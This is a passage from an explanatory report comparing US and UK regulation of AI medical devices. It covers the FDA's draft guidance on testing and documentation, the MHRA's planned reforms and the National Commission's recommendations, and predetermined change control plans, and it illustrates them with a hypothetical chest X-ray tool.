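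Most of the draft is about the application. Each main section explains why the FDA wants particular information, what the company should supply and where to put it. The agency also gives advice on design, testing and maintenance, but it is scattered among the reporting instructions and the appendices, so developers have to separate the advice on building a device from the instructions on documenting it.

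### Describing the device and its risks

The company first states that its device uses AI, then describes the inputs, the outputs, the intended users and how the device fits into their work. The makers of the X-ray tool would list the compatible X-ray machines and explain that a radiologist still reads every image. Some tools let a hospital adjust how suspicious an image must look before the software flags it. With a lower threshold, the software catches more collapsed lungs but also flags more healthy ones, so the makers would describe each setting and its accuracy.

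The FDA also wants screenshots, sample reports or a recorded demonstration of what users see. The labelling should cover where the training and test data came from, how experts established the right answers, how accurate the model is overall and in important subgroups, and its known limitations. In one of the agency's examples, the training set included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and doctors would benefit from knowing that when the model suggests the rare form. In another, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a data field called "sex", but one uses it for sex at birth and the other for what patients report.

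For the risk assessment, the FDA points companies to ISO 14971 and AAMI's 2022 report on applying it to AI. The FDA adds a risk that software engineers might overlook, which is that users lack information or misunderstand it. For example, a radiologist might trust an X-ray tool too much at the bedside without knowing that its makers never tested it on portable machines. The FDA cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk, such as on a warning label, may not be enough to control it.

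### Data

The advice on data is the most specific in the draft. Much of it is meant to catch shortcuts like the chest drain in collapsed-lung X-rays. The FDA gives the example of melanoma photographs in which the diseased cases are the ones with a ruler in the picture.

The agency therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that the company keep the test data away from the developers. It considers a single site generally inadequate for showing that the data represent the intended patients, and suggests that "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate.

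A British company that had tested the X-ray tool only in NHS hospitals would have to explain how those patients and British medical practice compare with American ones. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices. It was more lenient in 2023 with ProScan, whose two studies both took place outside the United States.

The people who label the images should work without seeing each other's answers. The company should report how many labelers there were, their qualifications, how much they disagreed and how it handled unclear cases. From this, an FDA reviewer would see whether the makers of the X-ray tool in the earlier example had dropped the disputed cases, but the draft has no rule against dropping them.

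The FDA makes a firmer recommendation on cleaning data. Developers may remove incorrect or incomplete images from the training data, but they should process test data only in ways that reflect real use. The makers of the X-ray tool could not delete blurred X-rays from the test set unless the finished product would also reject them.

### The model

The FDA wants developers to describe the model in enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The description should cover the model's architecture, its parameters, the training method and how the developers chose the threshold for a positive result. If they started from a pre-trained model, they should specify its training data and how they obtained the model.

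Nearly all of this section of the draft is about reporting. The FDA doesn't recommend one architecture over another or suggest how much training data is enough. This seems sensible, because methods change quickly and test results matter more than how a model was built. But the section gives developers almost no advice on how to train a model.

### Validation

Before starting the final test, the company should write down the study design, the analysis, the sample size and its justification, and the criteria for success. It should not adjust the model after seeing the results. These rules apply even if the test uses stored images, as the X-ray tool's test does.

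The FDA also recommends comparing the confidence interval with the target. If the makers of the X-ray tool had aimed for 85% sensitivity, the tool would barely pass, because the lower end of its interval is about 85%. The company chooses the target but should justify it clinically, for instance with earlier studies.

Two pieces of technical advice could change the tool's results:

- **Several images of one patient.** If the 200 positive X-rays came from only 100 patients, the images would not be independent. In the extreme case where the tool always gave both images of a patient the same answer, the test would have only 100 separate cases, and the interval would widen from 85–93% to about 83–94%.
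- **Rejected images.** Some products refuse to analyse images of poor quality, and the refused images may be the difficult ones. The FDA suggests assuming that the model would have got them all wrong. If the X-ray tool had rejected 10 more positive images, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 86% (180 of 210).

For software that helps doctors interpret images, the FDA typically relies mainly on reader studies. It also recommends checking that users can find the information they need and interpret it correctly.

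### Patient subgroups

Suppose 20 of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung were aged 80 or over, and the tool flagged 16 of those 20 and 164 of the other 180. Its sensitivity would be 80% in the older group and 91% in the rest, a difference that the overall figure of 90% doesn't show.

With only 20 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the older group runs from about 58% to 92%. The tool might miss two in five of these patients or fewer than one in ten. Even if it worked equally well at all ages, at least four of its 20 misses would fall in the older group by chance about one time in eight, so the makers cannot tell whether it works less well for older patients.

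The FDA wants companies to analyse results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and equipment. But a company needs enough patients in a subgroup for a proper statistical test only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it should try to include "reasonable numbers", which the agency does not define. The makers of the X-ray tool could report 80% with its wide interval and argue that they had followed the advice.

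Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within about five percentage points would require roughly 250 older patients with a collapsed lung, more than all the positive cases in the test. Doing the same for every subgroup would be impractical for many products, so the FDA has a good reason not to demand it. A more useful rule might set a minimum number of cases for the groups at highest risk, or require further data after sale when a confidence interval is very wide, but the draft does neither.

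The table applies the FDA's recommendations to the main decisions about the X-ray tool's test.

| Decision | What the FDA recommends | What the makers still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test images | Justify it before the study starts | The number, which depends on their target |
| Number of hospitals | More than one, and perhaps at least three in different parts of the US | How many cases each hospital supplies |
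| Labelling | Radiologists work independently | How many radiologists, and how to settle disagreements |
| Accuracy | Compare the confidence interval with a target | The target |
| Subgroups | Report results, with reasonable numbers in each group | What counts as reasonable |

An outsider could use the recommendation on hospitals almost without changes. The other recommendations would help a reviewer ask good questions, but two reviewers could still disagree about the answers.

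### Monitoring and cybersecurity

The FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor their devices after sale for changes in accuracy, which can happen when, for example, the patients or equipment change. It generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application unless the special controls for that type of device call for one. The agency may create such a control in a De Novo decision, and it can make a plan a condition of premarket approval. The makers of the X-ray tool could probably leave the plan out of their application, though they would still have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

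The cybersecurity section describes attacks specific to AI. An attacker might corrupt the training data, or subtly alter an X-ray so that the model misses a collapsed lung. The FDA recommends, at a minimum, feeding the software malformed inputs and having testers try to break in. The guidance is more specific here than on most questions about the model's accuracy, probably because security testing is a more mature field.

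### The public summary and the model card

The FDA recommends that public summaries of AI devices describe the type of model, the training and test data, how the company kept the two separate, and how it will update the model. It suggests a model card, a short, structured description of a model's purpose, data, accuracy and limits. The card is optional, and companies can choose their own format.

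The draft includes a completed example for an invented product that screens for "Disease X" using recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the example, the developers trained the model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems. It detected 4,200 of the 5,000 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 84%. The lower end of the confidence interval was 82.9%, above the target of 75%.

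A hospital could learn a lot from a summary like this, but the example contains mistakes that a company might copy. The table comparing the product with its predicate lists the product's sensitivity as 87%, a figure from development data, but the independent test gave 84%. The predicate's sensitivity was 82%, with an interval of 78% to 85%, so the correct figure would make the product's advantage much less clear. The training hospitals are called A and B and the test sites are called A to E, so a reader cannot tell whether two of the test sites also supplied training data, which would go against the FDA's own general advice.

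The example also has placeholders for the subgroups' confidence intervals. The FDA explains that it could not calculate them for a fictitious product and that real companies should include them. The smallest racial group makes up 0.3% of the test set, or about 75 patients. If a fifth of them had the disease, as in the whole set, there would be 15 cases. Detecting 13 of the 15 would give an interval of about 62% to 96%, so the example's figure of 83.6% looks more precise than it would be.

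### What "not for implementation" means

Every page of the draft is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and the FDA's notice in the Federal Register has a similar warning. The draft status does not change a company's legal duties, because final guidance would not create any either. The FDA explains in the draft that "should" means it recommends something but does not require it.

The FDA can also still change or drop anything in the draft. The makers of the X-ray tool would not break a rule by testing it at two US hospitals instead of three, and the FDA would not have to accept three as enough.

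The draft also mentions requirements that bind companies, such as the rules on labelling and reporting injuries. These apply whatever happens to the draft, as does the legal test for a 510(k). A reviewer who thinks that two hospitals are too few can ask for more data without mentioning the draft.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often FDA reviewers rely on the draft. The FDA drew on its experience of reviewing AI devices to write it, so many of the recommendations probably resemble questions that its staff already ask. For example, the special controls for ProScan's device type already required test data from separate sites. Companies therefore have a reason to follow the draft before it is final. Precision for Medicine, which sells services to device developers, describes the draft in a brochure as a set of FDA "expectations". That overstates its legal status, though following the draft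 may be good commercial advice.

Parts of the draft are out of date. It cites quality system rules that the FDA replaced in February 2026, though the FDA promised to update those references. The draft's risk advice also predates the international standard on machine-learning risk published in June 2026.

### Objections from industry

The FDA asked for comments on whether its advice matched the way developers work and covered generative AI adequately, on its approach to monitoring, and on what users need to know, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*. It had received 48 submissions when the comment period closed in April 2025, the insurer Medmarc reports in *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover all AI or only the more advanced kinds.

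AdvaMed, the main American lobby group for device companies, objected that the FDA had not fully acknowledged the existing rules on risk management and quality systems (RAPS). The objection has some merit, because the quality system rules already require a company to plan its validation and set acceptance criteria, and a second set of instructions could mean more paperwork for the same work. But those rules don't cover whether the test hospitals should differ from the training hospitals. The FDA also explains in the draft that companies can reuse their quality system documents in an application.

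The Combination Products Coalition, whose members make products that combine drugs and devices, thought the draft omitted important information about the product's life cycle. It asked the FDA to clarify which parts apply to manufacturers' internal processes. This would help developers, who often have to guess whether a sentence in the draft describes good engineering or only what to put in a submission.

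### The wait for a final version

Each year the FDA's device centre publishes lists of the guidance it hopes to issue in the next fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The A-list contains its priorities, and the B-list contains documents it will publish if resources permit. Guidance on AI devices did not get priority for fiscal 2023 but reached the A-list for fiscal 2024, according to Citeline's *What A Difference A Year Makes; AI Makes The A-List*. The FDA published the draft on 7 January 2025, and the comment period ended on 7 April.

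By then the Trump administration had slowed the FDA's work on guidance. It had ordered agencies to withdraw ten rules or guidance documents before issuing a new one, and had dismissed staff who worked on guidance. The lobby group AdvaMed complained that companies developing AI products faced more risk because the FDA had stopped publishing new AI guidance (Al-Faruque, 2025). In the rest of 2025 the FDA's device centre issued only one final guidance on AI, about plans for changing a model after authorisation (MedTech Dive).

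The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version of the guidance on the B-list, and the FDA did not publish it that fiscal year. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, alongside a planned draft on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA took comments on those priorities until 30 November and had not published a final version by 5 December.

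Being on the A-list does not guarantee that a guidance will be finished. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* explains that staff often have to leave guidance work to review applications or deal with urgent health problems, and that priorities can change at any time. The agency aims to finalize, withdraw or replace 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and all of them within five, if resources permit. For this draft, those periods end in April 2028 and April 2030.

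## The United Kingdom's planned new framework

The MHRA has not published a counterpart to the FDA's draft guidance, but the British government is changing its rules through two projects that began separately. One amends the 2002 Regulations, which cover all medical devices. The other follows the advice of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert group that the MHRA set up in September 2025.

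The MHRA published the draft amendments on 8 May 2026, four months before the Commission made its recommendations, so the drafters could not consider them. This matters most for how the law classifies software, because the draft largely keeps an arrangement that the Commission wants the MHRA to reconsider.

### The draft regulations

The MHRA put the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on a World Trade Organisation portal for other member countries to comment on, and surveyed companies about the likely costs and benefits. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament's approval (*MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, 2026).

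In March 2025 the government described its planned legal changes as "light-touch for software and AI products", according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). McAdams reported that the draft leaves the software provisions unchanged. But according to Latham & Watkins, the new classification rules expressly cover software, and manufacturers could have some future changes to their software approved in advance.

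The new rules broadly follow the EU's, with one large exception. Software that is a device in its own right would generally stay in Class I, whereas the EU currently puts most of it in Class IIa or higher. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some software down to Class I, which may bring the two systems closer.

The version of the X-ray tool that marks suspected collapsed lungs would probably be one of the exceptions. It is probably in Class IIa today under the rule on "direct diagnosis". The EU kept that rule in its newer regulation, so a British text modelled on the EU's probably keeps it too. The EU also extended the rule, putting devices for diagnosing patients in immediate danger in Class IIb. If the British rules include that extension, the tool might be in Class IIb when sold to emergency departments. The version that only sorts the radiologist's queue would probably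 stay in Class I, and nobody outside the company would have to look at its test results.

The draft also replaces the essential requirements with a list consistent with the EU's. For software, the EU list adds information security to what developers must take into account. But it still requires them to follow the "state of the art" without defining it, so an assessor who thought one test hospital was too few would still have no definition to cite.

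Two smaller changes could help that assessor. A manufacturer that relies on clinical data from another company's device would have to show that the two devices have equivalent technical, biological and clinical characteristics. This should be hard to show for two X-ray models trained on different images, although a lenient assessor might accept them as equivalent because both analyse the same kind of X-ray for the same purpose. The draft would also ban misleading or unsupported claims about a device's performance, including in sales material. The MHRA could use this ban against a company that advertised 90% sensitivity after testing its tool on patients from the training data, but it would be harder to use against a company that ran an honest test on few patients.

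### What happens if Britain relies on the FDA

Under the draft, an authorisation from the United States, Canada or Australia could support the sale of a qualifying device in Great Britain. There would be three routes, based on the device's risk. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices would declare their own compliance and register. Those in the two higher-risk groups would first need a Certificate of International Reliance from a British Approved Body. Latham & Watkins expect this pathway to open in 2028. It excludes the EU because the government was still deciding how long to accept CE marks.

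The FDA cleared nearly all AI devices on the US market through its 510(k) process, so few AI products could use the pathway if it excluded software cleared that way.

If it does qualify, and the makers of the X-ray tool have a 510(k) clearance, British patients could benefit. FDA staff would have read the results of the tool's own test, but an Approved Body might not if it sampled another of the company's products. The FDA would also have published a summary, so an NHS hospital could find out how many collapsed lungs were in the test.

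But the FDA's reviewers have no final development standard either. They would have judged the tool against its predicate, which might never have been sold in Britain, and decided for themselves whether 200 cases were enough. Britain would be relying on that judgement. An Approved Body could repeat the assessment before issuing its certificate, but the more it repeated, the less time the pathway would save.

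The evidence would also come largely from the US. A company that followed the FDA's draft guidance might test its tool at three US sites and none in Britain. The tool could find 90% of collapsed lungs at those sites but a smaller share in an NHS hospital with different X-ray machines.

Some products would have no FDA decision to rely on. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, for example, might have been exempt from FDA review, so its maker would have to use another route. The same would happen if the FDA exempted more radiology software from 510(k) review, as Harrison.ai asked.

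### The Commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) made 44 recommendations in three chapters, which cover regulation throughout a product's life, shared responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. The Commission has no legal powers, and many of the recommendations are for the MHRA to carry out. Its chair was Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, and its deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England.

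Several of the recommendations concern which products need an outside check and how strict it should be. The Commission wants the MHRA to review the Medical Devices Regulations and update them where necessary to suit software and AI, according to Robinson (2026) in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*. The Commission also asks the agency to consider regulating such products by function. This might partly answer the Royal College of Physicians' objection that two identical scribes could face different rules because of their marketing. The MHRA could, for instance, leave a scribe's summaries unregulated and assess only the feature that suggests diagnoses. The effect would depend largely on whether the agency defined a function by what the software does or, as now, by what its maker claims.

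The Commission said that regulators know too little about the risks and benefits of products whose makers have put them in Class I themselves. It thinks that some of these products may need more oversight than registration before anyone uses them, and that a new system should address the "known limitations" of self-declaration, as HTN reports. For example, the draft regulations would probably leave the queue-sorting version of the X-ray tool in Class I, and the MHRA may have to reconsider its classification soon after they take effect.

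#### Staged authorisation

The most novel recommendation is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would go into use under close supervision, and its maker would have to show that it was safe and worked well before fuller authorisation. According to HTN, the Commission suggested doing this through partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

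The idea addresses a weakness in tests on stored images. The X-ray tool's test images included a far higher share of collapsed lungs than a hospital would see. A supervised period in a working hospital would show how the tool performs on ordinary patients and how radiologists respond when about five in six of its flags are wrong.

At 20 cases in every 1,000 routine X-rays, the hospital would also need about 10,000 images to see 200 collapsed lungs. If the first stage covered only 1,000 images, it would include about 20 cases, too few for the MHRA to tell a good tool from a mediocre one. Radiologists would have to read every image carefully, including those the tool marked as clear, because otherwise nobody would count the cases it missed.

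The MHRA would therefore have to decide how much evidence a company needs to leave the first stage. If it published specific pass criteria, it would have written part of a development standard. If it instead decided case by case, companies would get an earlier start but still not know what they had to achieve.

#### Guidance, sandboxes and fines

The Commission also recommended guidance for manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people use a product and make mistakes with it. The guidance would cover development, design and testing, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England. The guidance could help the makers of the X-ray tool design a flag that radiologists notice but do not trust blindly. It would probably not tell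 them how to separate training and test patients or how many cases to collect.

Another recommendation is greater use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators try out products and rules together under supervision. Robinson reports that the MHRA should also be able to identify AI devices in use, including which version a hospital has. The draft regulations would partly achieve this by requiring every device to carry a unique identifier. The version matters as much as the product for software, because a hospital might install a retrained model under the same name.

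At present, breaching the device regulations is a criminal offence. *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* (Coates, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposals would also let the MHRA fine manufacturers that break the law and put patients at risk. Fines would probably be easier to use than prosecution, but the MHRA would still have to prove a breach. This is fairly simple if a company has no technical file or has lied in an advertisement. If the company tested its tool on too few patients, the MHRA would have to prove that the test fell short of the "state of the art", and the company could reply that nobody had told it how many were enough.

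### The government's response

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations and named ten priority areas. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives dates for three of the next steps:

- The MHRA will issue draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices after sale.
- In 2027 it will begin consulting on what should count as an AI-enabled medical device and how to classify one.
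- By spring 2027 there will be a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.

The government made a weaker commitment on staged authorisation, which it is only "exploring". Until the roadmap appears, it will be hard to hold anyone responsible for the recommendations that have no date.

An earlier government response is a reason to be careful about the word "accepted". The Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises ministers on regulating new technology, had recommended, among other things, that manufacturers of AI devices should have to show that they had dealt with bias and with the risk that a model works poorly in new settings. In March 2025 the government replied that the existing essential requirements would cover these risks, and that manufacturers already had to provide documented evidence that they met those requirements (HTN).

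This was technically correct. The makers of the X-ray tool must document that it is safe for its intended patients, but the requirements do not specify how much evidence is enough. The government could likewise accept the aim of some of the Commission's 44 recommendations and point to a general duty that already exists.

Funding could be another obstacle. The Council asked for a long-term funding commitment for the MHRA to build and run an AI framework, but the government accepted this only "in principle" in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. Classifying more software above Class I would also give Approved Bodies more work, and Reed Smith has warned that they already have little spare capacity.

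### What the AI Airlock has found

The MHRA already runs a sandbox, the AI Airlock. After a pilot, its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applicants. The products included tools for clinical note-taking, cancer diagnosis, rare eye disease and obesity care. According to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), the teams looked at how to keep generative AI within its intended purpose, how to manage changes and monitoring, and how to evaluate AI that analyses samples such as blood or tissue.

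One finding was that controlled tests may not reproduce how a product performs in practice. The MHRA concluded that companies should design pre-sale tests around the conditions of real use and plan their later monitoring at the same time. The finding supports the Commission's argument for staged authorisation, though seven products are a small sample.

Doctors who check a device's answers may trust it more and check it less once it seems reliable. Suppose radiologists using the X-ray tool accept all of its 180 correct flags and at first also find 15 of the 20 collapsed lungs it misses. Together they catch 195 of 200, or 97.5%. If a year later they find only five of the 20, the combined figure falls to 92.5%, even though the software has not changed. A reader study done before sale would miss this decline, so the MHRA wants companies to monitor human oversight over time.

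The Airlock teams also found that a statistically significant result is not always clinically important. Suppose the makers of the X-ray tool test two versions, each on 10,000 healthy X-rays, and measure specificities of 90% and 91%. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the better version would prevent only about ten false flags in every 1,000 routine X-rays. Now suppose the versions have sensitivities of 90% and 85%, each measured on a separate set of 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs. That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, the weaker version would miss one more patient in every 1,000. A company that looked only for statistical significance would act on the first difference and ignore the second.

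This advice is useful and could become a requirement. For example, a regulator could tell companies to define the smallest loss of sensitivity that would matter to patients and to test enough cases to detect it. So far the Airlock has only made recommendations for future guidance. It called for guidance on planned changes, updated advice on intended purpose, and specific advice on evaluating AI for laboratory tests. The laboratory-test advice could come closest to a development standard, but it would not cover the X-ray tool, which analyses images instead of samples.

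The third phase has £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. Its stated aims include turning the earlier findings into "clear, actionable regulatory guidance" (MHRA). Applications opened on 6 October 2026, and the MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November. The phase focuses on monitoring and on managing products after sale, so it may add little on how to test a model before sale.

### Reactions

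Most published reactions to the Commission were positive, but many come from MHRA's own announcement, which has a section for "supportive quotes". Some of the organisations that reacted had also worked on the recommendations. The Association of British HealthTech Industries (ABHI), a trade body that contributed to the Commission's technology working group, welcomed the promise of a predictable approach, which it said would help companies decide to invest. The BioIndustry Association, another trade body, asked for clear and predictable routes to market.

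The president of the Royal College of Radiologists said that gaps in the rules had kept AI from fulfilling its potential, and particularly welcomed support for monitoring products in use. Radiology has more AI products than any other specialty, and the college also contributed to the Commission.

HSSIB was pleased with the recommendation on human factors in particular. It had recently begun investigating the use of AI scribes in hospitals, and it thinks nobody fully understands their safety implications. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Hughes welcomed the government's commitments to monitoring and to redress for patients, though as deputy chair she had helped make the recommendations it accepted.

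Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, was more cautious. She said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. Staged authorisation would depend on all three, because hospital staff would have to supervise each new model and record its mistakes.

Industry and the Commission may disagree more openly once the MHRA consults on classification. techUK, responding to the Commission's earlier findings, complained of "over-classification" and wanted clearer rules so that low-risk AI is not unintentionally classed as a medical device. The Commission worries that some products get too little scrutiny in Class I. Both could be right about different products, but any rule that moves the queue-sorting tool up a class will probably also move up some harmless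 software.

### A development standard, or better routes to market?

The table shows what each planned measure would contribute to judging the X-ray tool's test of 1,000 images.

| Measure | Timing | Would it help an outsider judge the test? |
|---|---|---|
| New classification rules | Expected June 2027 | No, but they decide whether an outsider looks at it |
| Updated safety requirements | Expected June 2027 | Only in general terms |
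| Reliance on FDA decisions | Expected 2028 | No, Britain would use the FDA's judgement |
| Consultation on classification | 2027 | No, but the queue-sorting version might get an outside check |
| Staged authorisation | Under exploration | Yes, if the MHRA published criteria for passing each stage |
| Human factors guidance | Roadmap due by spring 2027 | Partly, on how radiologists use the tool |

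Most of these measures concern who checks a product and when. Such checks are useful even without a new standard, because an outside reviewer could find a serious mistake, such as the same patients appearing in the training and test data. But none commits the MHRA to writing guidance on how a company should separate its data, label its cases, choose its test sites and set its pass mark.

The MHRA could fill the gap without waiting for new legislation. Ministers can already designate technical standards, so they could designate IEC 63524, the planned standard for software that analyses lung images, if its final version is good enough. The MHRA could also publish its own detailed guidance, using what it learned in the Airlock.

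Either option would probably affect fewer products than it seems. Most devices registered in Great Britain carry a CE mark, and the government plans to keep accepting marks under the EU's newer rules. Companies using the EU route, or later an FDA route, could sell their products without following a British standard. NHS buyers could still ask for it, which might give it more influence than the law would.

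## Changing and monitoring a device after authorisation

The checks described so far mostly lead to a single decision before sale. This suits an AI model less well than a scalpel, which cuts the same way in every hospital. An AI model's makers usually want to retrain it as they collect more data, and its accuracy can fall even if nobody changes it.

Regulators call such a fall performance drift. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the FDA attributes drift to factors such as changes in clinical practice. Suppose that 150 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the X-ray tool's test images already had a chest drain, and that the model had learned to look for drains. It might have flagged 144 of those 150 images (96%) and only 36 of the other 50 (72%), for the same total of 180 out of 200. If a hospital then started to X-ray its patients earlier, so that only a third of the collapsed lungs it saw had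 a drain, the tool's sensitivity there would be 80%, even though neither the software nor its label had changed.

### Authorising changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model is often such a change. If every retraining required another 510(k), some companies would probably leave an old model in use too long.

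In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

This is the one subject on which the FDA has final guidance for AI devices of every kind. The agency issued the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) in December 2024, and the FDA (2025) reissued it in August 2025. The December text divides a plan into three parts:

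- A description of each change, with the reason for it. The company also states how often it expects to make changes, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software itself will install it.
- A protocol for making the changes. It covers how the company will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company sets the pass marks here, before it has any results.
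- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The agency will consider plans that let a model update itself, but suggests that companies limit how far the model can change and discuss the idea with reviewers first.

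### A plan for the X-ray tool

The makers of the X-ray tool might submit a plan like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

1. Changes. The company may retrain the model up to once a year on new X-rays of adults, to maintain or raise its accuracy. It may also add new X-ray machines that meet a listed minimum image quality. Every hospital gets the same version, and a named employee approves each release.
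2. Data. The company assigns each hospital either to training or to testing before it collects any images. Three radiologists label each image without seeing one another's answers, and the majority decides.
3. Retraining. The company starts when it has 5,000 new training images or when monitoring suggests a fall in accuracy. It changes the model's parameters but not its architecture.
4. Testing. The new version reads 2,000 new X-rays, of which 400 show a collapsed lung. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 85% for sensitivity and 86% for specificity. Neither figure may be more than two percentage points below that of the originally authorised version on the same images. Each new type of machine must also reach 85% sensitivity on 100 collapsed lungs of its own.
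5. Release. If a version fails, the company records the failure and does not release it. If it passes, the company updates the label, tells hospitals what has changed and keeps the old version available in case they need to go back.

To meet the sensitivity requirement, the new version would have to flag at least 354 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 88.5%. This is fairly strict, because a version whose true sensitivity was exactly 90% would fail about one time in seven by chance.

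The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the most recent one, because small losses can add up. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

The requirement for new test images reduces the risk of mistaking a chance high score for an improvement. Suppose the company trained ten versions of the model, each with a true sensitivity of 88%, and tested them all on the same 400 cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best of the ten would on average score above 90%, and the company might release it believing that the model had improved.

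The makers would have to consider trade-offs that the pass marks allow in the impact assessment. For example, a retrained model with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88% would pass. It would catch one more collapsed lung than the old version in 2,500 routine X-rays, but it would also flag 49 more healthy patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on how radiologists cope with the extra flags, which the test would not measure.

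### Changes that would still need an application

The table applies the FDA's guidance to this plan. The agency decides individual cases, so some of the answers could differ in practice.

| Change to the X-ray tool | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new adult X-rays, with every test passed | No | The plan covers it |
| Adding a new X-ray machine that passes its test | No | The plan covers it |
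| Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen | No | It does not affect safety, so the company just records it |
| Using one radiologist instead of three to label test images | Probably | The change is in the plan, but the company did not follow the protocol |
| Releasing a version that missed a pass mark | Probably | Same reason |
| Detecting misplaced feeding tubes as well | Yes | The plan does not include it |
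| Reading children's X-rays | Yes | The patients are outside the intended use |
| Reading X-rays without a radiologist | Yes | The intended use is different |
| Lowering the pass marks | Almost always | It changes the plan itself |

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the X-ray tool. A program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent images up the radiologist's queue. Its maker has a plan for improving sensitivity and adding X-ray machines. The maker then trains the model to find collapsed lungs too, and the new function is as accurate as the old one. The company still needs to submit a new application, because the FDA never reviewed how the company would test that function.

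If a company departs from its plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or a court order. When a new version fails its test, though, the company can investigate, conclude that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, and run the test again. Retesting is reasonable if a file was corrupted, but an optimistic company might also explain away a real failure.

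The main objection to these plans is that the FDA authorises a version that does not exist yet. The company tests the new version, decides whether it passes and keeps the results, which the agency does not intend to review even if the company later applies for something else. An inspector can ask for the records, but hospitals will usually have the new version long before that. How well a plan works therefore depends on the pass marks it sets.

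The FDA's guidance gives companies little help in choosing these criteria. An appendix contains more than 80 questions and considerations, such as "How will the sample size be determined?", and the hypothetical examples use letters like x and z in place of accuracy figures. The guidance recommends that completed plans include specific criteria whenever possible but, much like the January 2025 draft, leaves the company and its reviewer to agree on a number.

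### The British version

Britain does not have predetermined change control plans yet, although the MHRA has supported the idea since at least October 2023. That month it published five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada, the MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). The draft regulations of May 2026 would write these plans into law for software that is a device in its own right.

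Latham & Watkins explain that, under the draft, an Approved Body would have to approve the plan, and the manufacturer would keep it in the device's technical documentation. The manufacturer could then make the planned changes without repeating full certification. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* presents this as an answer to long-standing difficulties with software changes. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft also adds explicit cybersecurity duties.

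| | United States | Great Britain (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan | FDA | An Approved Body |
| Which devices | Any that need a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval | Software that is a device in its own right |
| What the public can see | The FDA recommends describing the plan in the device's public summary | The plan sits in the company's own technical documentation |
| Guidance for AI | Final | The MHRA has promised a draft by the end of December 2026 |

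The British plans would probably have a useful side effect, because an Approved Body would have to look at how the makers intended to test the X-ray tool before approving a plan for it, even if it had left the tool out of its sample of the company's files.

Class I software would not get this check. The makers of the version that only sorts the radiologist's queue could retrain it, test it by their own method and declare again that it complies, so they would have no reason to ask for a plan. The products that got the least scrutiny at the start would also get the least when they changed.

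IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published in August, may bring the two countries' approaches closer, though it sets no requirements. The forum wants pass marks to be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. It also warns that these plans make the first review more complex and that some countries may not accept them.

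### Why a fall in accuracy is hard to notice

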